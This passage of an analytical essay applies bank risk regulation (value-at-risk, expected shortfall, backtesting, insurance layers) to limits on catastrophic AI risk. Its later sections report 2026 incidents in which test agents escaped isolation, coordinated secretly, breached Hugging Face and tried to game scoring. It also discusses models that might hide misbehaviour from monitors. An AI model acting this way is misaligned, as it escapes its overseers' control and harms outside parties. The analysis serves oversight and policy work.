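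Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The rewrite may well make the framework stricter, but a company that can revise a limit just as a model reaches it is in the same position as JPMorgan in January 2012, when its chief executive raised a VaR limit that the bank had already exceeded. A bank's capital requirement is harder to change because the regulator sets it.

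### The European Union's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce their risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, sets out how. Koessler and colleagues consider the computation threshold a reasonable first filter but a poor measure of risk, since computation only roughly predicts what a model can do.

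A developer following the code compares its risk estimates with acceptance criteria and includes a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out everything it can do, and users getting around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or stop deploying it.

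This margin serves the same purpose as the multiplier of 3 that the Basel Committee applied to VaR in 1996, but the code doesn't fix its size. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. With a tenfold margin, its estimate must be below 1 in 100,000, while with a 10% margin, an estimate of 0.9 in 10,000 is low enough. The code also allows estimates to be labels such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. One of its examples combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but gives both ranges as the placeholder "X-Y".

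The developer decides whether its criteria limit probability, severity or both. Banks using internal models had much less freedom, because the Basel Committee set the confidence level, the period and the multiplier.

### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system that escapes human control. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

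The effect of a relative risk limit depends on its baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline moves, total risk can grow without any model breaking the limit. For example, if each new model may raise the annual probability of a catastrophe by up to 10% compared with the model before it, a developer that releases six models a year can triple the probability in two years, since $1.1^{12}\approx 3.1$. If every model had to stay within 10% of the first, the second such increase would break the limit.

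If developers may count the models they expect from rivals as part of the baseline, each can defend a reckless release on the grounds that the others are about to do the same. The European Commission argued similarly when it relaxed its bank capital rules because other countries were likely to relax theirs.

### The case for a numerical limit

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave the first full account of how numerical risk thresholds could work for frontier AI. They did not propose any numbers. In their example, the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points.

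Regulators of other industries do set numerical limits, but these differ enormously. The table shows two that Koessler and colleagues cite for the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people.

| Regulator | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

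The British regulator accepts a probability 1,000 times higher than the one its Swiss counterpart considers unacceptable, so copying another industry doesn't settle how much risk from AI is too much. Regulators could instead weigh the benefits of AI against its harms. Maritime regulators have done this for shipping using a ratio of benefit to risk taken from aviation, whose benefits they estimated from airlines' revenue. AI companies' revenue would be a worse measure of benefit because it may leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

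One argument for numerical thresholds is that they put different dangers on the same scale. A developer with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may tolerate ten times as much risk from one as from the other without knowing it. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to adjust the acceptable level of risk to fit a finished model. A numerical limit also lets developers look for the cheapest safeguards that meet it, much as banks in the 1990s wanted regulators to recognize better risk measurement.

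### The case against

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Researchers have few past incidents to learn from, and they don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A limit also gives a developer a reason to underestimate the risk. Begley and colleagues found evidence that banks understated their VaR when they were short of capital, which suggests that this is a serious problem. AI developers also lack the daily trading results that can contradict a bank's estimate.

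Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk estimate among several people to make it harder to manipulate. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much the model helps an attacker obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. They also recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. The regulator or developer sets a limit on acceptable risk, models how a capability could lead to harm, and then works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

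Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a deliberately caused pandemic. Suppose also that somebody makes an attempt in 2% of years, and that an attempt without AI succeeds 0.1% of the time. The risk without AI is then 0.2 in 10,000. A model that raises the success rate to 1% raises the risk to 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be the level at which 0.5% of attempts succeed, and a more capable model would need safeguards that bring the rate back down to 0.5% or less.

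But if somebody attempts such an attack in 10% of years instead of 2%, the risk is already 1 in 10,000 without AI, and the rule would forbid any model that helps at all. The right capability threshold depends on how often people make these attempts, which can't be learned by testing the model. Setting capability thresholds this way makes the assumptions visible, but it still requires a risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and until the estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

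In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts, who agreed with much of this (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though many skipped some questions. Scores run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
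| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

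The experts wanted risk estimates to be taken into account, but on average they neither supported nor opposed making them binding. This differs greatly from banking, where they are binding. On whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, respondents outside the private sector averaged 0.70, while the small group inside it averaged −0.08. The survey isn't fully independent support for Koessler's paper, since Schuett worked on both and the survey used the paper's definitions. It also predates the models that have reached OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

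By 2026 the practical problems were still unsolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes among them how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm and how to combine several risks into one decision. Combining risks is more pressing if each type of harm has its own threshold, as the experts in Schuett and colleagues' study favoured, because the permitted risks add up. If a developer is allowed a 1 in 10,000 risk from each of three unrelated causes, the total is about 3 in 10,000. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

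### Proposals modelled on bank regulation

Mehta's paper, presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, takes six mechanisms from bank regulation and adapts them to AI models that developers use internally. Company testers and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with plans already prepared. Three measures would then determine how strict the controls on each model are. The first, "Effective Compute-at-Risk", is

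$$\mathrm{ECAR}=C\cdot A\cdot R$$

where $C$ is the effective amount of computation used in training, $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

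Mehta's buffers are mostly operational, such as isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools or requiring more audits, whereas a bank's buffer is money. Requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry grow quickly. A standard table would limit how low a developer could score its own model, to prevent gaming. This borrows from banking's output floor, which Mehta wrongly describes as a cap on banks' modelled assets.

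Despite its name, Compute-at-Risk has little in common with value-at-risk. Like the other two measures, it estimates neither the probability of a catastrophe nor the number of deaths. The scales are also relative, so a model's score depends on what other developers have built. Suppose a model has an autonomy of 0.8, and another developer then builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it. The first model's autonomy falls to 0.4 and its score halves, though it is as dangerous as before. Mehta calls this re-anchoring appropriate for overseeing a whole industry, but a fixed scale would be safer.

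Mehta recognises that the comparison with banking is limited, because AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and no central bank could step in after a failure. Mehta also concedes that the ratios and tiers might give false assurance, and proposes testing them in exercises before relying on them.

A more literal way to copy bank regulation is to make AI developers hold capital in case their models act against human intentions. The reserve could be a share of revenue that rises with a model's capability and falls as evidence of its safety improves. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion and must hold 30% of it, or $15 billion. If a catastrophe killed a million people and each life were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, and the reserve would cover 0.15% of it.

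Capital can't absorb such a loss, but it could still influence behaviour. If holding the 15 billion costs 10% a year, the developer pays 1.5 billion a year for running a riskier model and would save money by making it safer. Tying the reserve to revenue is the weak point, because a model that a developer uses only internally earns nothing directly and so might need no reserve. Yet developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

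Neither Mehta's system nor the capital reserve includes an expected shortfall limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* names both value-at-risk and expected shortfall among the ways to summarise a distribution of harm, but it doesn't propose a limit on either. The numerical thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe are value-at-risk limits, as the first section explained.

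## What an expected shortfall limit would mean for AI catastrophe

A numerical risk threshold is a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, so an AI regulator could follow the Basel Committee and replace it with a limit on expected shortfall (ES). *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives formulas for both measures and suggests that ES can show catastrophic outcomes more clearly. This is true of some catastrophes, but ES gives odd results when a disaster is either very unlikely or fairly likely.

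### The formula for a single catastrophe

Suppose an AI system kills $S$ people in a year with probability $p$, and otherwise kills nobody. If $p$ is 1% or less, the chance of no deaths is at least 99%, so the 99% VaR is 0. If $p$ is above 1%, the VaR is $S$. Any VaR limit below $S$ therefore amounts to a rule that $p$ must not exceed 1%.

The VaR is $S$ at confidence levels above $1-p$ and 0 at the rest, so the ES at confidence level $c$ is

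$$\mathrm{ES}_c(L)=\frac{1}{1-c}\int_c^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du=S\cdot\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p}{1-c}\right\}$$

At the Basel level of 97.5%, a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5% makes up a fifth of the tail, so the ES is a fifth of $S$. At a probability of 2.5% or more, the catastrophe makes up the whole tail and the ES is $S$.

For any probability below 2.5%, the ES is $40pS$, which is 40 times the expected number of deaths. An ES limit of 4,000 deaths is therefore equivalent to a limit of 100 expected deaths a year. For a rare catastrophe, changing the confidence level only rescales the limit. If the regulator raised the confidence level to 99%, the multiple would be 100, and a limit of 10,000 deaths would again allow 100 expected deaths a year.

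The regulator would need to define ES carefully. For a system with a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, the formula gives an ES of 320 deaths. The looser definition in the BIS rulebook, the average of all losses above the VaR, gives 8 billion. A limit based on that definition would forbid any system with a nonzero risk of extinction.

### A million deaths or a billion

Suppose one AI system has a 0.5% chance of killing a million people in a year, and another has a 0.5% chance of killing a billion. Both have a 99% VaR of 0 deaths, so a VaR limit treats them as equally safe. Their 97.5% ES is 200,000 deaths and 200 million deaths, so ES corrects VaR's main fault, which is ignoring the size of the worst losses, as it does for a bank.

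The same property lets one ES limit cover disasters of every size. The first section's threshold was a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI kills more than a million people. A catastrophe with that probability and exactly a million deaths would have an ES of 4,000 deaths. The table compares the two rules, assuming the regulator sets its ES limit at 4,000.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Highest annual probability under the threshold | Highest annual probability under the ES limit |
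|---:|---:|---:|
| Just over 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 million |

Under the ES limit, a disaster ten times as large has to be ten times less likely. Some people would want a steeper trade-off, because a disaster that kills everyone also ends any chance of recovery. If the regulator squared the deaths before averaging, as Armstrong and Brigo suggested for trading losses, a disaster ten times as large would have to be a hundred times less likely. The regulator would also have to assign extinction a finite number, because any chance of an infinitely bad outcome would break the limit.

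### When expected shortfall stops responding

Now fix the loss at 8 billion deaths, roughly the whole human population, and vary the probability.

| Annual probability of extinction | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | 99.99% ES | Expected deaths |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 0 | 3.2 million | 800 million | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 320 million | 8 billion | 8 million |
| 3% | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 240 million |
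| 50% | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion |

A 3% chance of extinction and a 50% chance have the same ES, because extinction makes up all of the worst 2.5% of outcomes in both cases. A higher confidence level looks stricter but makes this worse, because at 99.99%, ES stops rising once the probability of extinction reaches 0.01%.

If the regulator forbids any system over the limit, this hardly matters for extinction, since a 3% chance would break any sensible limit. It does matter if the regulator limits the increase in risk over a baseline, as many developers prefer. Suppose existing systems pose a 3% annual risk of extinction and a new one would raise it to 10%. The new system adds nothing to the ES, so it would pass a limit on the increase.

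An ES limit also permits frequent, smaller harms. A limit of 4,000 deaths allows an AI system that is certain to kill 4,000 people every year, because the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes is then 4,000. For rare disasters, the same limit allows only 100 expected deaths. A regulator could avoid both problems by limiting expected deaths directly. This gives the same result as ES for rare catastrophes, and expected deaths keep rising as catastrophes become more likely.

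ES has a distinct role only if the regulator subtracts benefits from harms. Suppose an AI system saves a million lives every year through better medicine and has a 0.01% annual chance of killing a billion people. It saves far more people than the 100,000 it is expected to kill each year, so a rule based on averages would allow it. ES gives a rare catastrophe 40 times as much weight as a certain benefit, so the system's ES is 4 million deaths minus the million lives saved, or 3 million. An ES limit of 4,000 would therefore block it.

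But if the developer claimed that the system would save 5 million lives a year, the ES would be minus 1 million and the system would pass. The same weakness lets a bank offset a rare billion-dollar payout with a large enough premium, and a developer can exaggerate future benefits more easily than a bank can exaggerate a premium. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk thresholds usually count only harm, while regulators consider benefits when they choose how much harm to accept. That seems safer, but it leaves ES with little advantage over a plain limit on expected deaths.

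### Disagreement about the probability

ES is proportional to the probability $p$ of a rare catastrophe, so an error in $p$ produces the same proportional error in ES. If one assessor puts the annual chance of extinction from a system at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, their ES figures are 320,000 deaths and 320 million deaths. By comparison, in the Basel Committee's 2014 trial, nearly half of the banks' ES estimates for the same portfolio were within 25% of the median.

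The regulator would also have to decide how to combine such estimates. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an ES of 160 million. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 32,000, which gives an ES of 10 million. Neither method is obviously right, and the choice between them changes the result by a factor of 16.

ES includes no penalty for ignorance either. Suppose one developer has good evidence that its system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another thinks its system is probably harmless, but sees a 1% chance that the true probability is 10%. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and report the same ES, though the second developer knows much less. If the regulator wants more caution from that developer, it has to add a separate safety margin.

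The problem is worse when a regulator adds up several dangers, because the largest and rarest one tends to dominate the total. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that at most one of the disasters happens in a year.

| Danger | Annual probability | Deaths | Contribution to 97.5% ES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 1% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | 10 million | 400,000 |
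| AI system escapes human control | 0.001% | 8 billion | 3.2 million |

The total is about 3.6 million, while the 99% VaR is only 10,000. Almost nine-tenths of the total comes from the danger researchers know least about. If its probability were 0.01% instead of 0.001%, the total would rise ninefold. Doubling the probability of the cyberattack would raise the total by about 0.1%.

It would help if the probability of disaster could be tied to something easier to measure. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) explores when the probability that an AI system crosses a critical threshold can be related to the probability of an extreme loss. Its hypothesis is that the two probabilities converge near the threshold, where a small change in the system can alter the whole tail. If so, a regulator that knew where the threshold was could learn something about the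 tail by monitoring how close a system was to it. The hypothesis also implies that a minor upgrade could multiply a system's ES.

### Which parts of the calibration carry over

The Basel Committee chose the 97.5% level for expected shortfall to match the old 99% VaR. An AI regulator has no earlier figure to match, because developers' capability thresholds contain no probability or number of deaths.

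A regulator could borrow a figure from another industry. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear regulator considers the yearly risk of death that one plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If an AI system exposed everyone on Earth to the lower of these risks, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year and the ES would be 320,000, which is 80 times the limit of 4,000 used above. A nuclear accident mainly threatens people within reach of one plant, so a limit that is strict for a power station can be very loose for a technology that might kill everyone.

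#### A stress period without a past crisis

Banks calculate ES from price movements in the worst year since 2007. AI has had no comparable catastrophe, so a regulator can't copy this step. It could instead write its own scenario of a bad year.

In the earlier example of a deliberately caused pandemic, somebody attempts an attack in 2% of years and 0.5% of attempts succeed with the model's help. The annual probability of a successful attack is 0.01%, and if the pandemic kills 10 million people, the ES is 40,000 deaths. A stressed version would assume that somebody makes the attempt, which raises the probability to 0.5% and the ES to 2 million deaths.

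With the stressed figure, the regulator no longer has to estimate how often people attempt an attack. If attempts actually happen in 10% of years, the ordinary ES rises to 200,000 but the stressed ES stays the same. The regulator still has to estimate how many attempts succeed, but tests can provide at least some evidence about that. The limit would have to be higher because the stressed figure assumes that an attack takes place.

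If the regulator also copied the Basel Committee's fallback of assuming the maximum possible loss, it would assign a loss of 8 billion deaths to any AI system that might cause extinction, however small the probability. This would in effect ban the system until the developer produced a scenario the regulator accepted. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is sensible, but the regulator would have to say which outcomes count as possible, or a developer could never release anything.

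#### The time needed to withdraw a system

The nearest AI equivalent of a bank's liquidity horizon is the time a developer needs to withdraw a released system after discovering that it is dangerous. A developer that runs a model on its own computers might switch it off within a day. If people have downloaded copies, the developer can't withdraw them, and the risk lasts as long as the copies remain useful.

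Suppose a system in use has a one in a million chance each day of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The table shows the risk between discovering the danger and withdrawing the system.

| Time to withdraw | Probability of the disaster | 97.5% ES |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 0.0001% | 40 |
| 10 days | 0.001% | 400 |
| 1 year | 0.036% | 14,600 |
| 10 years | 0.36% | 146,000 |

The idea of a horizon applies well to AI, but the Basel formula for it doesn't. When a bank's horizon grows from 10 days to 120, the formula multiplies its ES by about 3.5, the square root of 12, because gains on some days offset losses on others. Nothing offsets deaths, so in this example the same change in horizon multiplies the ES by 12. If a harmful system copied itself and the damage doubled every ten days, the damage after 120 days would be about 4,000 times the damage after the first day.

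Mehta proposes that developers prepare emergency shutdown plans, modelled on the "living wills" that describe how to wind up a failing bank. Preparing a plan would show, before any crisis, which other systems depend on the model. A regulator could also require practice shutdowns and use the time they take as the horizon.

Banks may overlook that others will be selling at the same moment, and AI developers could similarly overlook that their rivals may have to withdraw models when they do. Mehta describes how one technique for getting around a model's safeguards may work on similar systems at several companies. If those companies all had to withdraw their models together, customers couldn't switch to a rival, and a hospital or power company that relied on one of the models might press for it to stay on.

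#### Diversification and very rare losses

The Committee's limit on diversification would have no effect as long as the total probability of all the disasters stays below 2.5%. ES is then 40 times the expected number of deaths, and expected deaths add up exactly, so a developer gets no reduction for having several unrelated dangers. The Basel multiplier of 1.5 would also be pointless when estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

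The Committee's treatment of default risk is a more useful precedent. It kept VaR for that risk, at a 99.9% level over one year, and an AI catastrophe would be rarer than the one-in-1,000-year loss this level represents. Suppose a regulator simulates 100,000 possible years for a system whose true chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in a million per year. There is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe appears in the simulation, in which case the estimated ES is zero. If one appears, the estimate is ten times too high.

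Switching to VaR would make the estimate stable but useless, because the 99.9% VaR of such a system is zero. At these probabilities, simulation adds nothing to the regulator's starting assumptions. The regulator would do better to publish those assumptions and show how the ES changes as they vary.

### A buffer or a prohibition

The largest difference is in what the expected shortfall figure is used for. A bank can usually take twice the risk if it holds twice the capital, and that capital absorbs losses when they come.

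No reserve could absorb the loss from human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate and there would be no later period in which to rebuild the reserve. An ES limit on extinction can therefore only permit or forbid a system, not charge a developer for taking more risk.

AI developers have no central bank to rescue them. They also lack another banking safeguard that Mehta names, trading partners who continually reassess a bank's risk and charge it more when they become worried.

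Even in banking, capital doesn't prevent every failure. Roos, in *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book and fat tails*, calculated how often losses would exceed a multiple of ES when large losses are common, and found that the new market risk requirements on their own would not prevent a large number of insolvencies. A banking regulator can accept some failures because other banks take over the customers, but even one extinction would be too many. Small annual risks also accumulate, so a 1 in 10,000 chance each year becomes about 1% over a century.

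Turning ES into a prohibition also removes one of its main attractions, which is that it changes smoothly as the probability of a loss rises. For a bank, a 10% error in the ES estimate changes the capital requirement by about 10%. Under a prohibition, a small difference in an estimate near the limit can determine whether a system goes ahead. A developer whose estimate is slightly above the limit could gain billions of dollars by finding a reason to lower it.

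For extinction, the choice between VaR and ES makes almost no difference. Because the loss is always the same, an ES limit of 4,000 deaths only requires that the annual probability of extinction not exceed 1 in 80 million, and a VaR limit with the matching confidence level would forbid the same systems. ES is more useful for disasters of different sizes, where it stops a developer from treating a million deaths and a billion deaths as the same event.

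### Pricing smaller disasters

The strict choice between permission and prohibition applies only to losses that nobody could pay for. If an AI system caused $5 billion of damage by disabling a country's payment systems, its developer could compensate the victims. Liability, insurance and reserves could put a price on that risk, much as capital requirements do for banks, and give the developer a reason to reduce it.

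In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover the first layer, of about $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively covers the second, of about $13 billion. The government covers the third. The table applies the same layers to AI disasters, assuming that each layer starts where the previous one ends. The largest loss in the table is the earlier example of a million deaths valued at $10 million each.

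| Total damage | Insurers | Industry | Government |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | About $9,987 billion |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the scheme with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market while keeping power companies accountable. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that mandatory insurance could do something similar for AI, because insurers would have a financial reason to study the risks and encourage safer designs. Trout doesn't claim insurance can replace regulation.

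The layers have the same fault as VaR, however. Once the damage passes $13.5 billion, insurers and the industry pay the same amount whether the total is $14 billion or $10 trillion. A developer that cared only about its own costs would have no reason to prevent the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one. It would be like Armstrong and Brigo's trader, who can lose no more than a job however much the bank loses.

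The government could correct this by charging for its layer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a proposal for the state to act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. If the $10 trillion disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the fair premium for the government's share would be about $1 billion a year. A disaster half that size would cost the developer about half as much to insure, so the premium would respond to severity, as ES does and VaR doesn't.

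The premium would also depend on the same unreliable probability. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the government would be charging a tenth of the right price. The Price-Anderson scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but insurance against very rare disasters will usually look profitable until one happens. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) foresees other disputes about which events count as an AI incident and how much cover developers should need for incidents of different severity.

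A mispriced premium for a $5 billion accident is a tolerable mistake because somebody can pay the difference afterwards. Nobody can do so once the damage exceeds what a government could pay, a point reached well before extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls existential risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable", and a state insurer would be no better able to pay the claim. A regulator that used both premiums and risk limits would have to choose the severity at which a developer can no longer just pay a premium and must instead show that its system stays below the limit.

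## Testing and enforcing a limit on AI catastrophe

A developer that has to show its system's risk is below a limit needs an estimate that someone else can check. Bank supervisors compare a risk model's estimates with trading results and with the traders' own figures, and can withdraw permission to use the model. The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well these methods would work for AI.

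### Backtesting without catastrophes

A trading desk produces about 250 results a year to compare with its VaR. Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual probability of a catastrophe is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$. After five years without a catastrophe, a regulator could say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about 45%. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

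A regulator could instead count precursors, smaller events that share some causes with a catastrophe. One kind is an AI system bypassing its controls and entering computers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task independently. Some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

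METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated an attack by AI agents with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

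In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has tested that figure yet, but it suggests that precursors to a catastrophe may be common enough to count.

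A regulator could backtest a developer's risk estimates by asking it to forecast how many breaches of each severity it will have in a year. Suppose a developer forecasts an average of one serious breach. If the forecast is correct, four or more will happen in only about 2% of years, so four would be strong evidence that the developer had underestimated the risk. The regulator could then require a wider safety margin, much as a bank's capital multiplier rises when its losses exceed its value-at-risk too often.

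The regulator would have to decide what counts as one event. Almost any forecast would fail if each of the 700 agents counted separately, but a forecast of one breach a year would look accurate if the attack counted once. Because the statistics assume independent events and these agents were helping one another, it makes more sense to count the attack once and record its scale separately.

A bigger difficulty is that a bank's loss appears in its accounts the same day, while a breach is recorded only if somebody notices it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. A developer with poor monitoring would record fewer breaches and look safer. A regulator could correct for this by staging harmless breaches. If the developer notices six out of ten staged breaches, three recorded real ones suggest about five took place.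 The correction would be too small if real breaches are harder to notice than staged ones.

### From small incidents to the largest

Even a complete record of small breaches is weak evidence about the chance of an enormous one. Suppose ten incidents a year each cause more than $1 million of damage, and a regulator wants to know the chance of one that causes more than $10 trillion, the figure used earlier for a disaster that kills a million people. Heavy-tailed losses are commonly assumed to follow a power law, in which the number of incidents larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The chance of the $10 trillion incident then depends on $\alpha$.

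| $\alpha$ | Annual chance of a $10 trillion incident |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | About 1 in 300 |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | About 1 in 3 billion |

If the true value of $\alpha$ is 1, an estimate from ten incidents has a typical error of about 0.3, so the regulator could not confidently rule out 0.5 or 1.5. The answers for those two values differ by a factor of ten million.

The calculation also assumes that the largest events have the same causes as the small ones. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and many of their breaches were easy to see afterwards. A system secretly working against its developer would have reason to avoid small, visible incidents. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because these models might have learned to avoid detection.

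Repeated breaches of a limit prove that a developer's controls fail, but a year without breaches doesn't prove that they would stop a more capable system. UBS had a clean record until 2007. A regulator could reasonably tighten a limit after a bad record but not relax it after a good one.

The drawback is that a developer would then gain nothing by looking for breaches. METR had a similar worry during its investigation, that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A regulator could reduce the problem by punishing a concealed breach much more severely than a reported one.

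### Whether OpenAI foresaw the breach

The Basel attribution test checks whether a bank's risk model explains its actual profits and losses. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check whether a developer's risk assessment had allowed for an incident that later occurred. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach contains enough detail to try this. The table lists the main events as OpenAI describes them.

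| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training gain unauthorised internet access, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents in a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after OpenAI restricts the service |
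| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw in the same service and break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and link it to the breach |

OpenAI had foreseen the general kind of incident, since it designed its controls partly to prevent unauthorised outside connections. It had not expected agents to coordinate, exploit unknown flaws in supporting software or find indirect routes to the internet. It had also given many agents tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

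In May this was perhaps an understandable failure of imagination, but by 5 July people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate, exploit an unknown flaw and reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found and restarted the tests, and agents found another flaw within days. Its position was similar to that of a bank that had the relevant prices but left them out of its model.

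The day before the June alert, METR had said it was reassuring that OpenAI was detecting and reporting its models' misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. OpenAI's tools did detect the activity the next day. The failure was in how people responded, which an evaluation of a model can't measure.

This attempt at an attribution test has a weakness, because OpenAI explained the purpose of its controls only after they had failed. A fair test needs a dated forecast, so a regulator could require each developer to state the probability of each type of breach in advance, and then score the forecasts by squared error. Squared error works for scoring forecasts of a probability, but not of expected shortfall.

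Suppose the true chance of a certain breach is 20% a year, and one developer forecasts 20% while another forecasts 1%. If the breach happens, their squared-error penalties are 0.64 and 0.98. If it doesn't, they are 0.04 and 0.0001, so the worse forecaster usually looks slightly better. The average penalties are 0.16 and 0.196, and it would take about 70 independent forecasts to show with reasonable confidence which developer is more accurate. A regulator could collect that many only by combining different types of breach, and even then the scores would cover events that happen fairly often, not catastrophes.

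Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar without the probabilities. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. It has since agreed to test four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. Such claims can be false. OpenAI found that, in a training run behind the model that led the July attack, it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting off-limits parts of their environment.

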